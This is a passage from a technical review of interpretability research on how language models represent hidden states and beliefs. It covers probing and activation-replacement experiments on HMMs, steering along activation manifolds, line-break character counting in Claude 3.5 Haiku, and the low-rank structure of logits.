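3. Change the activation at the last token, using information from a second sequence for which the target's largest entry is different, and see whether the model's prediction changes accordingly.

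The first step removes the nearly constant directions that distorted the least-squares probe on Mess3, but it could also remove a direction that varies little and that the model still uses. A ridge penalty alone is more selective. Emneby and colleagues show that a strong penalty favors directions that vary with the target and gives no weight to a direction that varies a lot but is unrelated to it.

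On a three-state HMM, nine directions were enough to decode the belief well in layers 0 to 3 and 20 to 26. With 243 directions, decoding was almost perfect from layer 1 onward, and the decoded beliefs formed a noisy fractal. The 243-direction result in early layers is weak evidence that the model has calculated a belief, because 243 numbers could hold a long record of recent tokens. Dai and colleagues' shuffled control cannot rule this out.

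For the third step, they tried three kinds of replacement. One replaced the whole activation, one only its k main coordinates, and one made the smallest change that would make the probe report the new belief. They compared two HMMs with four states and four tokens:

| | Slow mixing, noisy tokens | Fast mixing, clear tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Second-largest eigenvalue | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Steps for an old belief to lose half its influence, without new evidence | 6.6 | 1 |
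| Belief in layers 0 to 2 | Decodable, but replacing the activation fails | No such gap |
| Replacing a bigram prediction | Almost no effect | Nearly as effective as replacing the belief |
| Replacing a linear n-gram prediction | Strongest effect of the algorithms compared | Strong effect |

In the slow-mixing HMM, the model's predictions agreed with the linear n-gram's after 64 tokens. The predictions of the spectral method and the bigram model, which uses only the latest token to predict the next, still differed after 4,096.

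Dai and colleagues conclude that later layers bypass the belief found in layers 0 to 2, but the replacement changes the activation at only one position, so later layers can recover the original belief from the earlier tokens. In the fast-mixing HMM, replacing the latest token's activation is enough to change the prediction because that token almost determines the state. The slow-mixing result shows that the early activation at the last position doesn't determine the prediction by itself, but early beliefs at many positions may still contribute together.

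A further test replaced activations at the positions just before the last one and left the last one unchanged. Replacing one position did almost nothing, but replacing four to six was often enough to transfer the second sequence's prediction, especially in later layers and with noisy tokens. This is consistent with the model using only a short window of recent tokens. However, activations in later layers may already summarize much earlier tokens, so the test does not show how far back the model uses the text.

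A more basic weakness of the comparison between algorithms is that a replacement counts as a success if the model then makes the algorithm's prediction. This tends to favor algorithms that predict much as the model does, whatever happens inside the model. It could explain why bigram predictions had so little effect in the slow-mixing HMM, where they differ most from the model's. With four states and four tokens, the next-token distribution also generally determines the belief, so a replacement in a late layer may only be replacing the prediction.

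OLMo-2-1B's activations contained a decodable belief, but no replacement had the expected effect, not even replacing the whole activation with the one from a second sequence. After the last layer, that replacement makes the output identical to the output for the second sequence, so a failure there can only mean that OLMo doesn't make the expected prediction even when it is given that sequence directly. Dai and colleagues instead treat the result as another case of information that the model doesn't use.

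These experiments show more about how models represent the generator's state than about how they represent which generator produced the prompt. Dai and colleagues decoded the weights that a linear n-gram would have learned from the prompt, with the smallest errors in early and late layers. But the prompts for each probe all came from the same HMM, so the weights differed only by chance between prompts, and a probe could get a low error by always predicting their average.

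### When a window and a belief are the same function

Dai and colleagues conclude that language models use something like a "soft n-gram", a window over recent tokens with weights learned from the prompt, rather than optimal step-by-step inference. They also find that the models approach optimal predictions, which may seem to conflict with this conclusion.

The two findings are compatible because a model can make the same predictions from a window of recent tokens as from a belief about the hidden state. If the last n tokens make any earlier belief irrelevant, a table with one entry for each sequence of n tokens gives the same outputs as Bayesian updating. Testing the outputs then can't show which method the model uses, and the belief can be decoded in either case.

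Even for processes that never forget, short windows do well on average. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved a bound that has a short derivation for stationary processes. Let e(n) be the average excess loss of the best predictor that sees only the last n tokens. The sum

e(0) + e(1) + e(2) + …

equals the information that the past contains about the future. In an HMM with m hidden states, this is at most log m, because the past affects the future only through the current state. The terms never increase, so e(n) is at most (log m)/n. For four states, a window of 14 tokens is always within 0.1 nats per token of the optimum, and one of 139 tokens is within 0.01. Sharan and colleagues conclude that average error is a poor measure of whether a model captures long-range structure.

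A better test would compare contexts that end in the same n tokens but call for different predictions. The Even process, one of the examples in the study by Riechers and colleagues, provides them. It always emits an even number of 1s between two 0s. After an odd run of 1s, the next token must be another 1, and after an even run (in this version) 0 and 1 are equally likely. A window shorter than the run can't tell whether its length is odd or even:

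| 1s since the last 0 | Probability of 0, ideal observer | Probability of 0, best six-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ½ | ½ |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | ½ | ⅓ |
| 11 | 0 | ⅓ |

The window's average loss is only about 0.03 bits per token above the optimum, so a difference that is obvious after long runs would barely show up in the loss. The Golden Mean process, which never emits two 1s in a row, could serve as a control because its latest token always determines its state.

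A pretrained model might fail on long runs because it never inferred the rule from the prompt, so researchers would have to check that it handles runs of two and three before testing longer ones. Failure only beyond a certain length would then suggest a fixed window. Success at every length would rule out a fixed window but would not prove step-by-step updating, because the model could find the last 0 and count from there.

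Dai and colleagues' slow-mixing HMM would allow a similar test with noisy evidence. With an eigenvalue of 0.9, about half of an earlier difference in belief remains after six steps, unless new tokens override it. Researchers could keep the last six tokens fixed, vary the earlier ones, and check whether the model's predictions change as much as Bayes' rule requires.

### Inferring a mean and a spread

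Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied how a model infers the generator itself. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a fixed mean and standard deviation. The model has a separate token for every number from 0 to 999, so its next-token distribution can be compared directly with the true one. The two were close after about 100 numbers. That is too few to reveal the shape of such a wide curve, so the model seems to start with a bias toward bell curves.

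Sarfati and colleagues plotted the activations for lists with different means and found that they formed a smooth curve. Lists with the same mean but different spreads formed another. Adding the shift for the mean to the shift for the spread did not correctly predict the activations for other combinations. This is unsurprising, at least near the output, because the effect of the mean on a bell curve's log-probabilities is inversely proportional to the square of the standard deviation. The same change in the mean therefore has four times the effect when the standard deviation is 50 instead of 100.

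A linear probe distinguished nine means from 300 to 700 with 87% accuracy in the first layer and 99% in the last. The high accuracy in the first layer suggests that a rough average of the number tokens may be enough for this task. Each probe direction was useful only for nearby means. For example, a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked less well on pairs further from those values. But the directions changed smoothly enough that the direction for 350 could be estimated from those of its neighbors.

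This shows that no single direction represents the mean. Sarfati and colleagues take it as evidence against purely linear representations, but the belief about the mean could still be encoded linearly. With nine possible means, the possible beliefs form an eight-dimensional simplex in which each corner is certainty about one mean, and a path that visits the corners in order has to bend.

### A sudden change of mean

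In another experiment, the first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the later numbers had a mean of 700. The mean of the model's predictions soon moved to 700. The spread of the predictions widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

An ideal observer that assumes the distribution never changes would adapt much more slowly, because it averages over the whole list. After 300 numbers from the new distribution, it would still predict a mean of 392. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model isn't an ideal Bayesian observer under standard assumptions. The assumption that fails may be that the distribution never changes. An observer that considers a change possible would also adapt quickly. One that already knew both distributions would adapt after only a number or two, since a typical number from the new distribution is about 3,000 times as likely under that distribution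 as under the old one.

When the list switched back and forth every 1,000 numbers, the model responded faster to later switches, and its activations took a more direct path between the two regions. One would expect both changes if the model had begun to treat the list as the output of a generator with two hidden states, though the evidence is preliminary.

### Steering in a straight line or along the curve

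Sarfati and colleagues also tried to change the predicted mean from 300 to 500 by editing the last layer's activations. Moving them halfway along the straight line to the average activation for 700 produced the right mean but much too wide a distribution. Moving them along a smooth curve through the averages for intermediate means kept the standard deviation close to 100. The straight line's failure is more informative than the curve's success, which is partly built into the method because the curve passes through the average activation for lists whose mean is 500.

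That failure has two possible explanations. Sarfati and colleagues think the straight line leads to activations that the model never produces naturally. Alternatively, the model may encode beliefs linearly, in which case the halfway point should represent 300 and 700 as equally likely means. The prediction would then have two peaks and a standard deviation of √(100² + 200²), or about 224. The spread also widened naturally after the change of mean, when uncertainty was justified. Researchers could test the two explanations by checking whether the widened distribution has two peaks, and whether one further number near 300 or 700 narrows the prediction to that mean.

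According to *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), examples in a prompt change a model's belief in a concept by providing evidence, while steering changes the concept's prior probability. Steering would then add a constant to the concept's log-odds, so a steered model should need more or fewer examples to adopt it.

Straight lines cause problems in other tasks too. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, found that a nonlinear method outperformed linear steering, especially for concepts whose activations were strongly curved. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They fitted one curve to the average activations for each answer and another to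 the output distributions, then measured how well distances between activations correlated with distances along the output curve:

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Steering along the activation curve moved the model's answer through the values in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Steering in a straight line made probability jump between values that aren't neighbors. A mixture of two beliefs would also produce such jumps, because an even mixture of Monday and Thursday gives no probability to the days between. But near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens became more likely than any single day, month, letter or age. A mixture of two confident answers would not produce that, so at least some straight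 paths seem to lead to activations that the model doesn't normally produce.

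## Hidden state in natural text

Nobody can write down the process that generates English, so researchers can't calculate exact beliefs about its hidden state to compare with a model's activations. This is why Levinson could not check the candidate simplexes in Gemma-2-9B. The studies of number sequences in prompts avoided the problem by choosing the generator. Researchers can also avoid it by studying a part of the state that anyone can calculate from the text, planting an artificial hidden variable in the text, or measuring how many dimensions a model's predictions need without identifying any states.

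### Where a line should end

Much of the text that language models are trained on, including source code, old emails and scanned court rulings, has a fixed line width. Predicting a line break in such text requires the number of characters in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word. The input doesn't give any of these directly, because it is a list of tokens without their lengths. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, predicts these line breaks.

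The character count resembles an Othello board, because the earlier text fixes it exactly. The line width is uncertain at first. Each break reveals that the finished line fitted and that adding the next word would have made it too long. One of the examples is the opening of the Gettysburg Address with a maximum width of 40 characters, where an ideal observer could reason as follows:

| Line | Length | Next word | Length with the next word | Widths still possible |
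|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | fathers | 42 | 34 to 41 |
| 2 | 40 | a | 42 | 40 or 41 |
| 3 | 39 | dedicated | 49 | 40 or 41 |
| 4 | 37 | men | 41 | 40 |

By the third line, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability for every width from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of five. Gurnee and colleagues did not test how close the model comes to ideal inference about the width. They suggest it might estimate the width from the longest line so far, which is the ideal observer's lower bound, or from an average of recent lines.

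### The curve of character counts

A linear probe on the residual stream after an early layer recovered the character count with an R² of 0.985. The average activations for the counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, and six dimensions contain 95% of the curve's variance.

Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. If 150 counts lay on a straight line, either their activations would differ greatly in size or neighboring counts would be too close to tell apart. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps nearby counts distinguishable and all the vectors about the same length.

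The researchers found this curve using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reads several layers together. Ten of its sparse features respond to the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider at higher counts. Usually two features are active at a time, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Together the ten features reproduce the whole curve, with slight kinks.

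These features tile the curve, as theory predicts for SAEs, so a single variable looks like ten. But the features also led the researchers to that variable. An earlier attempt using only probes had made little progress, partly because the researchers had not known to separate the character count from the line width. They understood the features' roles only after testing them on text with known line lengths, and such tests would be harder to arrange for a variable that nobody can calculate.

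Two interventions show that the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's subspace from one early layer greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. In the second test, the current line had 42 characters, the line width was 50 and the next word was "aluminum", which did not fit. The researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count. Doing this in three early layers, and only within the six dimensions, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

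### Attention heads that measure the remaining space

The model stores the width of a line on a similar curve, at the token for the line break. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths are only weakly aligned, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. Some attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate the two curves when they compute queries and keys. After the rotation, each count is almost perfectly aligned with a width slightly greater than itself. These heads therefore attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width.

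This would not work if each quantity were encoded as a distance along one direction, because the head would multiply the count by the width, and the product would keep growing with both instead of peaking near the end of a line.

One such head gives similar output with 5 and with 17 characters left, so the model combines several heads with different offsets to get a precise estimate. Later in the network, it represents the number of characters left and the length of the predicted word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary fitted to average activations separated the two cases in real data with an AUC of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

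The model computes the character count by summing the outputs of many attention heads. Each head attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output is a rough estimate of the number of tokens so far, multiplied by an average length of about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer estimate the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97. As in the one-layer Mess3 networks, attention adds up contributions from many positions instead of updating a state one token at a time.

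The result is only approximately right. Probes for the exact count had a typical error of five characters, even though the text determines the count exactly. Near the end of a line, an ideal predictor would shift the probability of every word that doesn't fit onto the line break, but Haiku doesn't seem to do this. Inserting "@@", which marks the start of a changed section in some code listings, drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of 180 other two-character insertions had only a moderate effect.

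In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same curve in open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-410M. They report that a model's size alone does not determine how well it places line breaks.

For the character count, researchers have identified the state, the features, the circuit and the effect on the output in a single production model, which is more than they have identified for any other variable in ordinary text. But an ideal observer would be certain of the count, and Gurnee and colleagues did not study how Haiku handles its own uncertainty about it. The case is therefore stronger evidence that Haiku tracks state than that it represents a probability distribution over states.

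### Planting a hidden variable in a text

Jerpelea created a hidden variable that does leave an observer uncertain. A teacher model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote ordinary text while Jerpelea steered it along one of eight SAE directions at every token. The eight directions were nearly perpendicular and had no natural order, so Jerpelea arranged them in a ring and used a Markov chain to switch between them. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 or moved to either neighbor with probability 0.025 each, so a direction lasted about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea compares the variable to the gradually changing emotion in a story, which Bigelow and colleagues study in *Stories in Space* (2026).

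The exact belief is possible to calculate because the teacher's probabilities are known for each direction. For a given text so far,

T(x)[i,j] = (probability of moving from i to j) × (probability that the teacher, steered along j, writes x next)

These matrices change with the text, unlike those in an ordinary HMM, but the update rule is the same. At every step, Jerpelea also recomputed the teacher's activations for the earlier text without steering. Otherwise, those activations could have carried information about past states that a reader of the text would not have.

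A 110-million-parameter student model then learned to predict about 102 million tokens of this text. Jerpelea fitted a ridge regression from its activations to the exact beliefs and compared it with a control student. The control's training text used the same eight directions for the same average time, but each switch could lead to any of the other seven with equal probability. Both students read the same test documents, in which the states followed the ring:

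| | R² for the belief | Most likely state is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Student trained on the ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Student trained with random switches | 0.41 | 52% |
| Ideal observer | 1 | 76.2% |

Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Most of the ring student's score therefore comes from recognizing the active direction, which the control could do nearly as well. Only the difference of 0.08 can reflect knowledge of the ring. The two students performed equally well before the first switch in each document, so the advantage appeared only once there was a previous state to learn from. This fits the idea that the ring student combines its earlier belief with the transition probabilities, but the effect is small and Jerpelea did not test the idea with interventions.

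### How leakage can draw a ring

Jerpelea also tested whether the student arranges the eight states themselves in a ring. He averaged the activations over all tokens written in each state. In layers 9 to 11, the eight averages appeared in the correct ring order when plotted along the two main directions of variation.

He then realized this could be an artifact. Just after a switch from state 2 to state 3, the activations may still contain traces of state 2. Because the previous state is always a neighbor, such traces would pull the average for state 3 towards the averages for states 2 and 4.

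This effect can produce a ring even when the states' own vectors have no ring structure. Suppose the eight states have perpendicular vectors of equal length, and each average contains 80% of its own state's vector and 10% of each neighbor's. Any pattern across the eight averages is a sum of waves around the ring. Mixing with neighbors reduces a wave with one cycle to 94% of its original size, and waves with two, three and four cycles to 80%, 66% and 60%. The one-cycle wave is then the largest, so principal component analysis shows the averages in order around a ring.

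To remove the leakage, Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first switch in each document. The ring disappeared from the two main directions. He then looked for it in any other plane by fitting

average for state i ≈ u cos(2πi/8) + v sin(2πi/8)

where u and v are vectors. At layer 11, this explained 38% of the variance between the averages. There are 2,520 ways to arrange eight states in a ring, and the true arrangement fitted best of all. For the control student, and for another trained on unsteered text, it ranked near the middle.

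The ranking is strong evidence that the ring exists, but the ring is only a modest part of the geometry. The same fit explains two sevenths (29%) of the variance when averaged over all 2,520 arrangements, whatever the positions of the eight points.

Using only the first stay may not fully separate the arrangement of the states from beliefs about them either. An ideal observer can never rule out a recent switch, so while the text is in state 3, the observer assigns more probability to states 2 and 4 than to states farther away. If a student copied this belief, its averages for neighboring states would also be closer together. The effect may be small, since the ring student's belief probe was no better than the control's on these tokens.

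### Counting dimensions without knowing the states

It is possible to ask how much state a text has without naming any of its hidden variables. One measure is the rank of the table of pasts against futures, which is the number of linear dimensions needed to generate the text. If each entry is the probability of a continuation after a context, then in an HMM with k hidden states, each row of the table is

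belief after the context × table of continuation probabilities from each hidden state

The second table has k rows, and every row of the large table is a mixture of them, so the large table's rank is at most k. Singh and colleagues use this argument to show that the rank is a lower bound on the number of hidden states. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) defines the rank of a language model in the same way.

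In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026) measured a related table for real models. Each entry is a logit, the score that the softmax converts into a probability. For context h, continuation f and next token z, the entry is the log-probability of z after h and f, minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary. The full table is too large to compute, so they sampled up to 10,000 contexts and 10,000 continuations, mostly from Wikipedia, and kept the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation.

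They then calculated the table's singular values, which measure how much each further dimension contributes to it. The i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α):

| Model | α |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.536 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.561 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 0.563 |
| Gemma-1B | 0.565 |
| Llama-1B | 0.573 |
| OLMo-1B before training | 0.374 |

If α is greater than ½, a fixed number of dimensions captures any given share of the table (measured by the sum of its squared entries), however many contexts and continuations one adds. If α is less than ½, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to the size of the table. α was above ½ for all the trained models and below it for the untrained one. Within each model, α hardly changed with sample size, so Golowich and colleagues expect the same law to hold for much larger tables.

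Calling these numbers "low rank" is generous, though. If the power law held exactly with α = 0.56, about 180 dimensions would capture half of an infinitely large table, but capturing 90% would take more than 100 million. The fit leaves out the largest singular value, so the true figures will differ. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) reports a further test on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which using ten times as many dimensions reduced the average error by only about a fifth. The contributions of further dimensions shrink gradually, so there is no clear cutoff that would fix the number of dimensions in the model's state.

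### Why the architecture does not explain the result

Every transformer has some built-in low-rank structure. Its next-token scores are a linear function of the last layer's activations, so a table of these scores can't have a rank higher than the number of those activations. This limit, known as the softmax bottleneck, applies only to the next token.

The larger table includes scores for tokens that come after a further continuation, and the network computes new activations for every combination of context and continuation. The architecture doesn't require the effects of context and continuation to separate into a few dimensions. Golowich and colleagues give an example in which the next-token table has rank 1 but the rank of the larger table grows exponentially with the length of the text.

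They also used the structure to generate text. They approximated a target prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows for up to 40,000 other prompts. To continue the target, they gave OLMo-1B only the other prompts, each followed by the text generated so far, and combined the scores with the same weights. Over 15 tokens, the total KL divergence from the model's normal predictions was 2.85, compared with 10.79 when they fitted the weights to the next token alone and 17.77 when the model saw only the last five tokens. Even when the other prompts were made of randomly shuffled tokens, the divergence was only 4.95.

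The weights therefore hold much of what the model needs from the prompt to continue it. But tens of thousands of weights are not a compact state, and the researchers had to query the model on the target prompt to find them.

### Logits are not probabilities

A low-rank table of logits does not imply that the model holds a belief about a few hidden states. The two kinds of table correspond to different kinds of state:

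| | Table of probabilities | Table of logits |
|---|---|---|
| What is linear in the state | Probability of every continuation | Score of every next token, after any continuation |
| How a token updates the state | Multiply by a matrix, then divide by the total | Multiply by a matrix |
| Rank for an HMM with k hidden states | At most k | No such limit in general |

The midpoint between two contexts depends on whether we average their probabilities or their logits. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the first has probability 0.99 after one context and 0.5 after another. Averaging the probabilities gives it 0.745, which is the right prediction for an observer who thinks the two contexts are equally likely. Averaging the logits gives it a probability of 0.91.

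Golowich and colleagues prove that having a low logit rank is equivalent to being a simple recurrent model in which each token multiplies the state by its own matrix (which may also depend on the position) and a softmax turns the state into a prediction. Language models therefore behave approximately as if they had a state that updates linearly. But the state's coordinates need not be probabilities, and the state for a mixture of two beliefs generally does not lie on the straight line between the states for each belief.

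### The shape of a variable's values

Many language models represent the months on a circle and the years on a curve. Each month or year has one point, usually an average over many contexts, whereas belief geometry has one point for each context.

The theory of optimal prediction only loosely constrains where these points lie. A linear probe can compensate for stretching, so it can recover beliefs about the day of the week whether Monday's point is close to Tuesday's or far away. But if the model linearly encodes arbitrary beliefs over the seven days, the points can't all lie in one plane, because those beliefs need six dimensions. If the points lay on a flat circle, many different mixtures of days would share a point.

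Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, explain what distances between values could mean. They treat a concept as a set of values with distances between them, such as the number of days between two dates. They assume that each value has a unit vector and that, for nearby values, the cosine of the angle between the vectors is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance. If φ(z) is the vector for value z and d is the distance between z and z′, then

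|φ(z) − φ(z′)|² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) d²

A small step in the concept thus produces a proportional step in the activations. These steps add up, so the length of any path along the curve is proportional to the length of the same path in the concept, however much the curve bends. In GPT-2's activations for the years of the twentieth century, the order of the years along the curve had a rank correlation above 0.99 with their true order. However, the argument relies on an assumption about cosines and does not explain why training would produce cosines that satisfy it.

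### Circles from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the shapes back to the training text. They begin with word embeddings, which are vectors learned only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Earlier work had shown that these vectors follow the main eigenvectors of a table whose entries are approximately

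log (how often words i and j occur together / how often they would by chance)

In Wikipedia, the table's entry for two months depends mostly on the number of months between them, so January and March have about the same value as June and August. Each row is then a shifted copy of the row above it, and the eigenvectors of every such table are waves: a sine and a cosine with one cycle per year, another pair with two cycles, and so on. The first pair places the months on a circle. The later pairs have smaller amplitudes and add ripples to the circle.

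A similar calculation works for years. Nearby years tend to appear together, and the association fades roughly exponentially with the time between them. The eigenvectors are again waves, but because years do not wrap around, they produce an open, rippled curve.

The ripples also resolve the conflict with beliefs. For the seven days of the week, the theory gives three pairs of waves, which together span six dimensions, exactly enough to encode any belief about the day linearly. A plot of the first two dimensions would still show a circle.

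The predicted shapes closely matched those in word embeddings and in the activations of a large language model, although the proof covers only the embeddings. At moderate embedding sizes, the shapes also remained when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentions two months. They attribute this to a hidden variable, the time of year, that also influences many other words. Even if "January" and "February" never occur together, both occur with words for winter weather. A hidden variable of the text can therefore shape how its values are arranged in the model's representations through word counts, without the model having to infer that variable in any particular context.

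This offers another explanation for Jerpelea's ring. Neighboring states follow each other in the same documents, so words common in one state occur near words common in its neighbors. The student could have learned the ring from those associations instead of from the rule for moving between states. Jerpelea suggests planting a chain whose order conflicts with the meanings of its states, such as one that links colors in an order unrelated to their similarity. That would show whether the planted order can override the similarity of the colors, but it would not separate the two explanations, because the planted order also changes which words occur near each other. A chain that always moves around the ring in one direction would help, because counts that ignore word order do not distinguish the next state from the previous one. Only a model that had learned the rule would assign the next state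 a higher probability.
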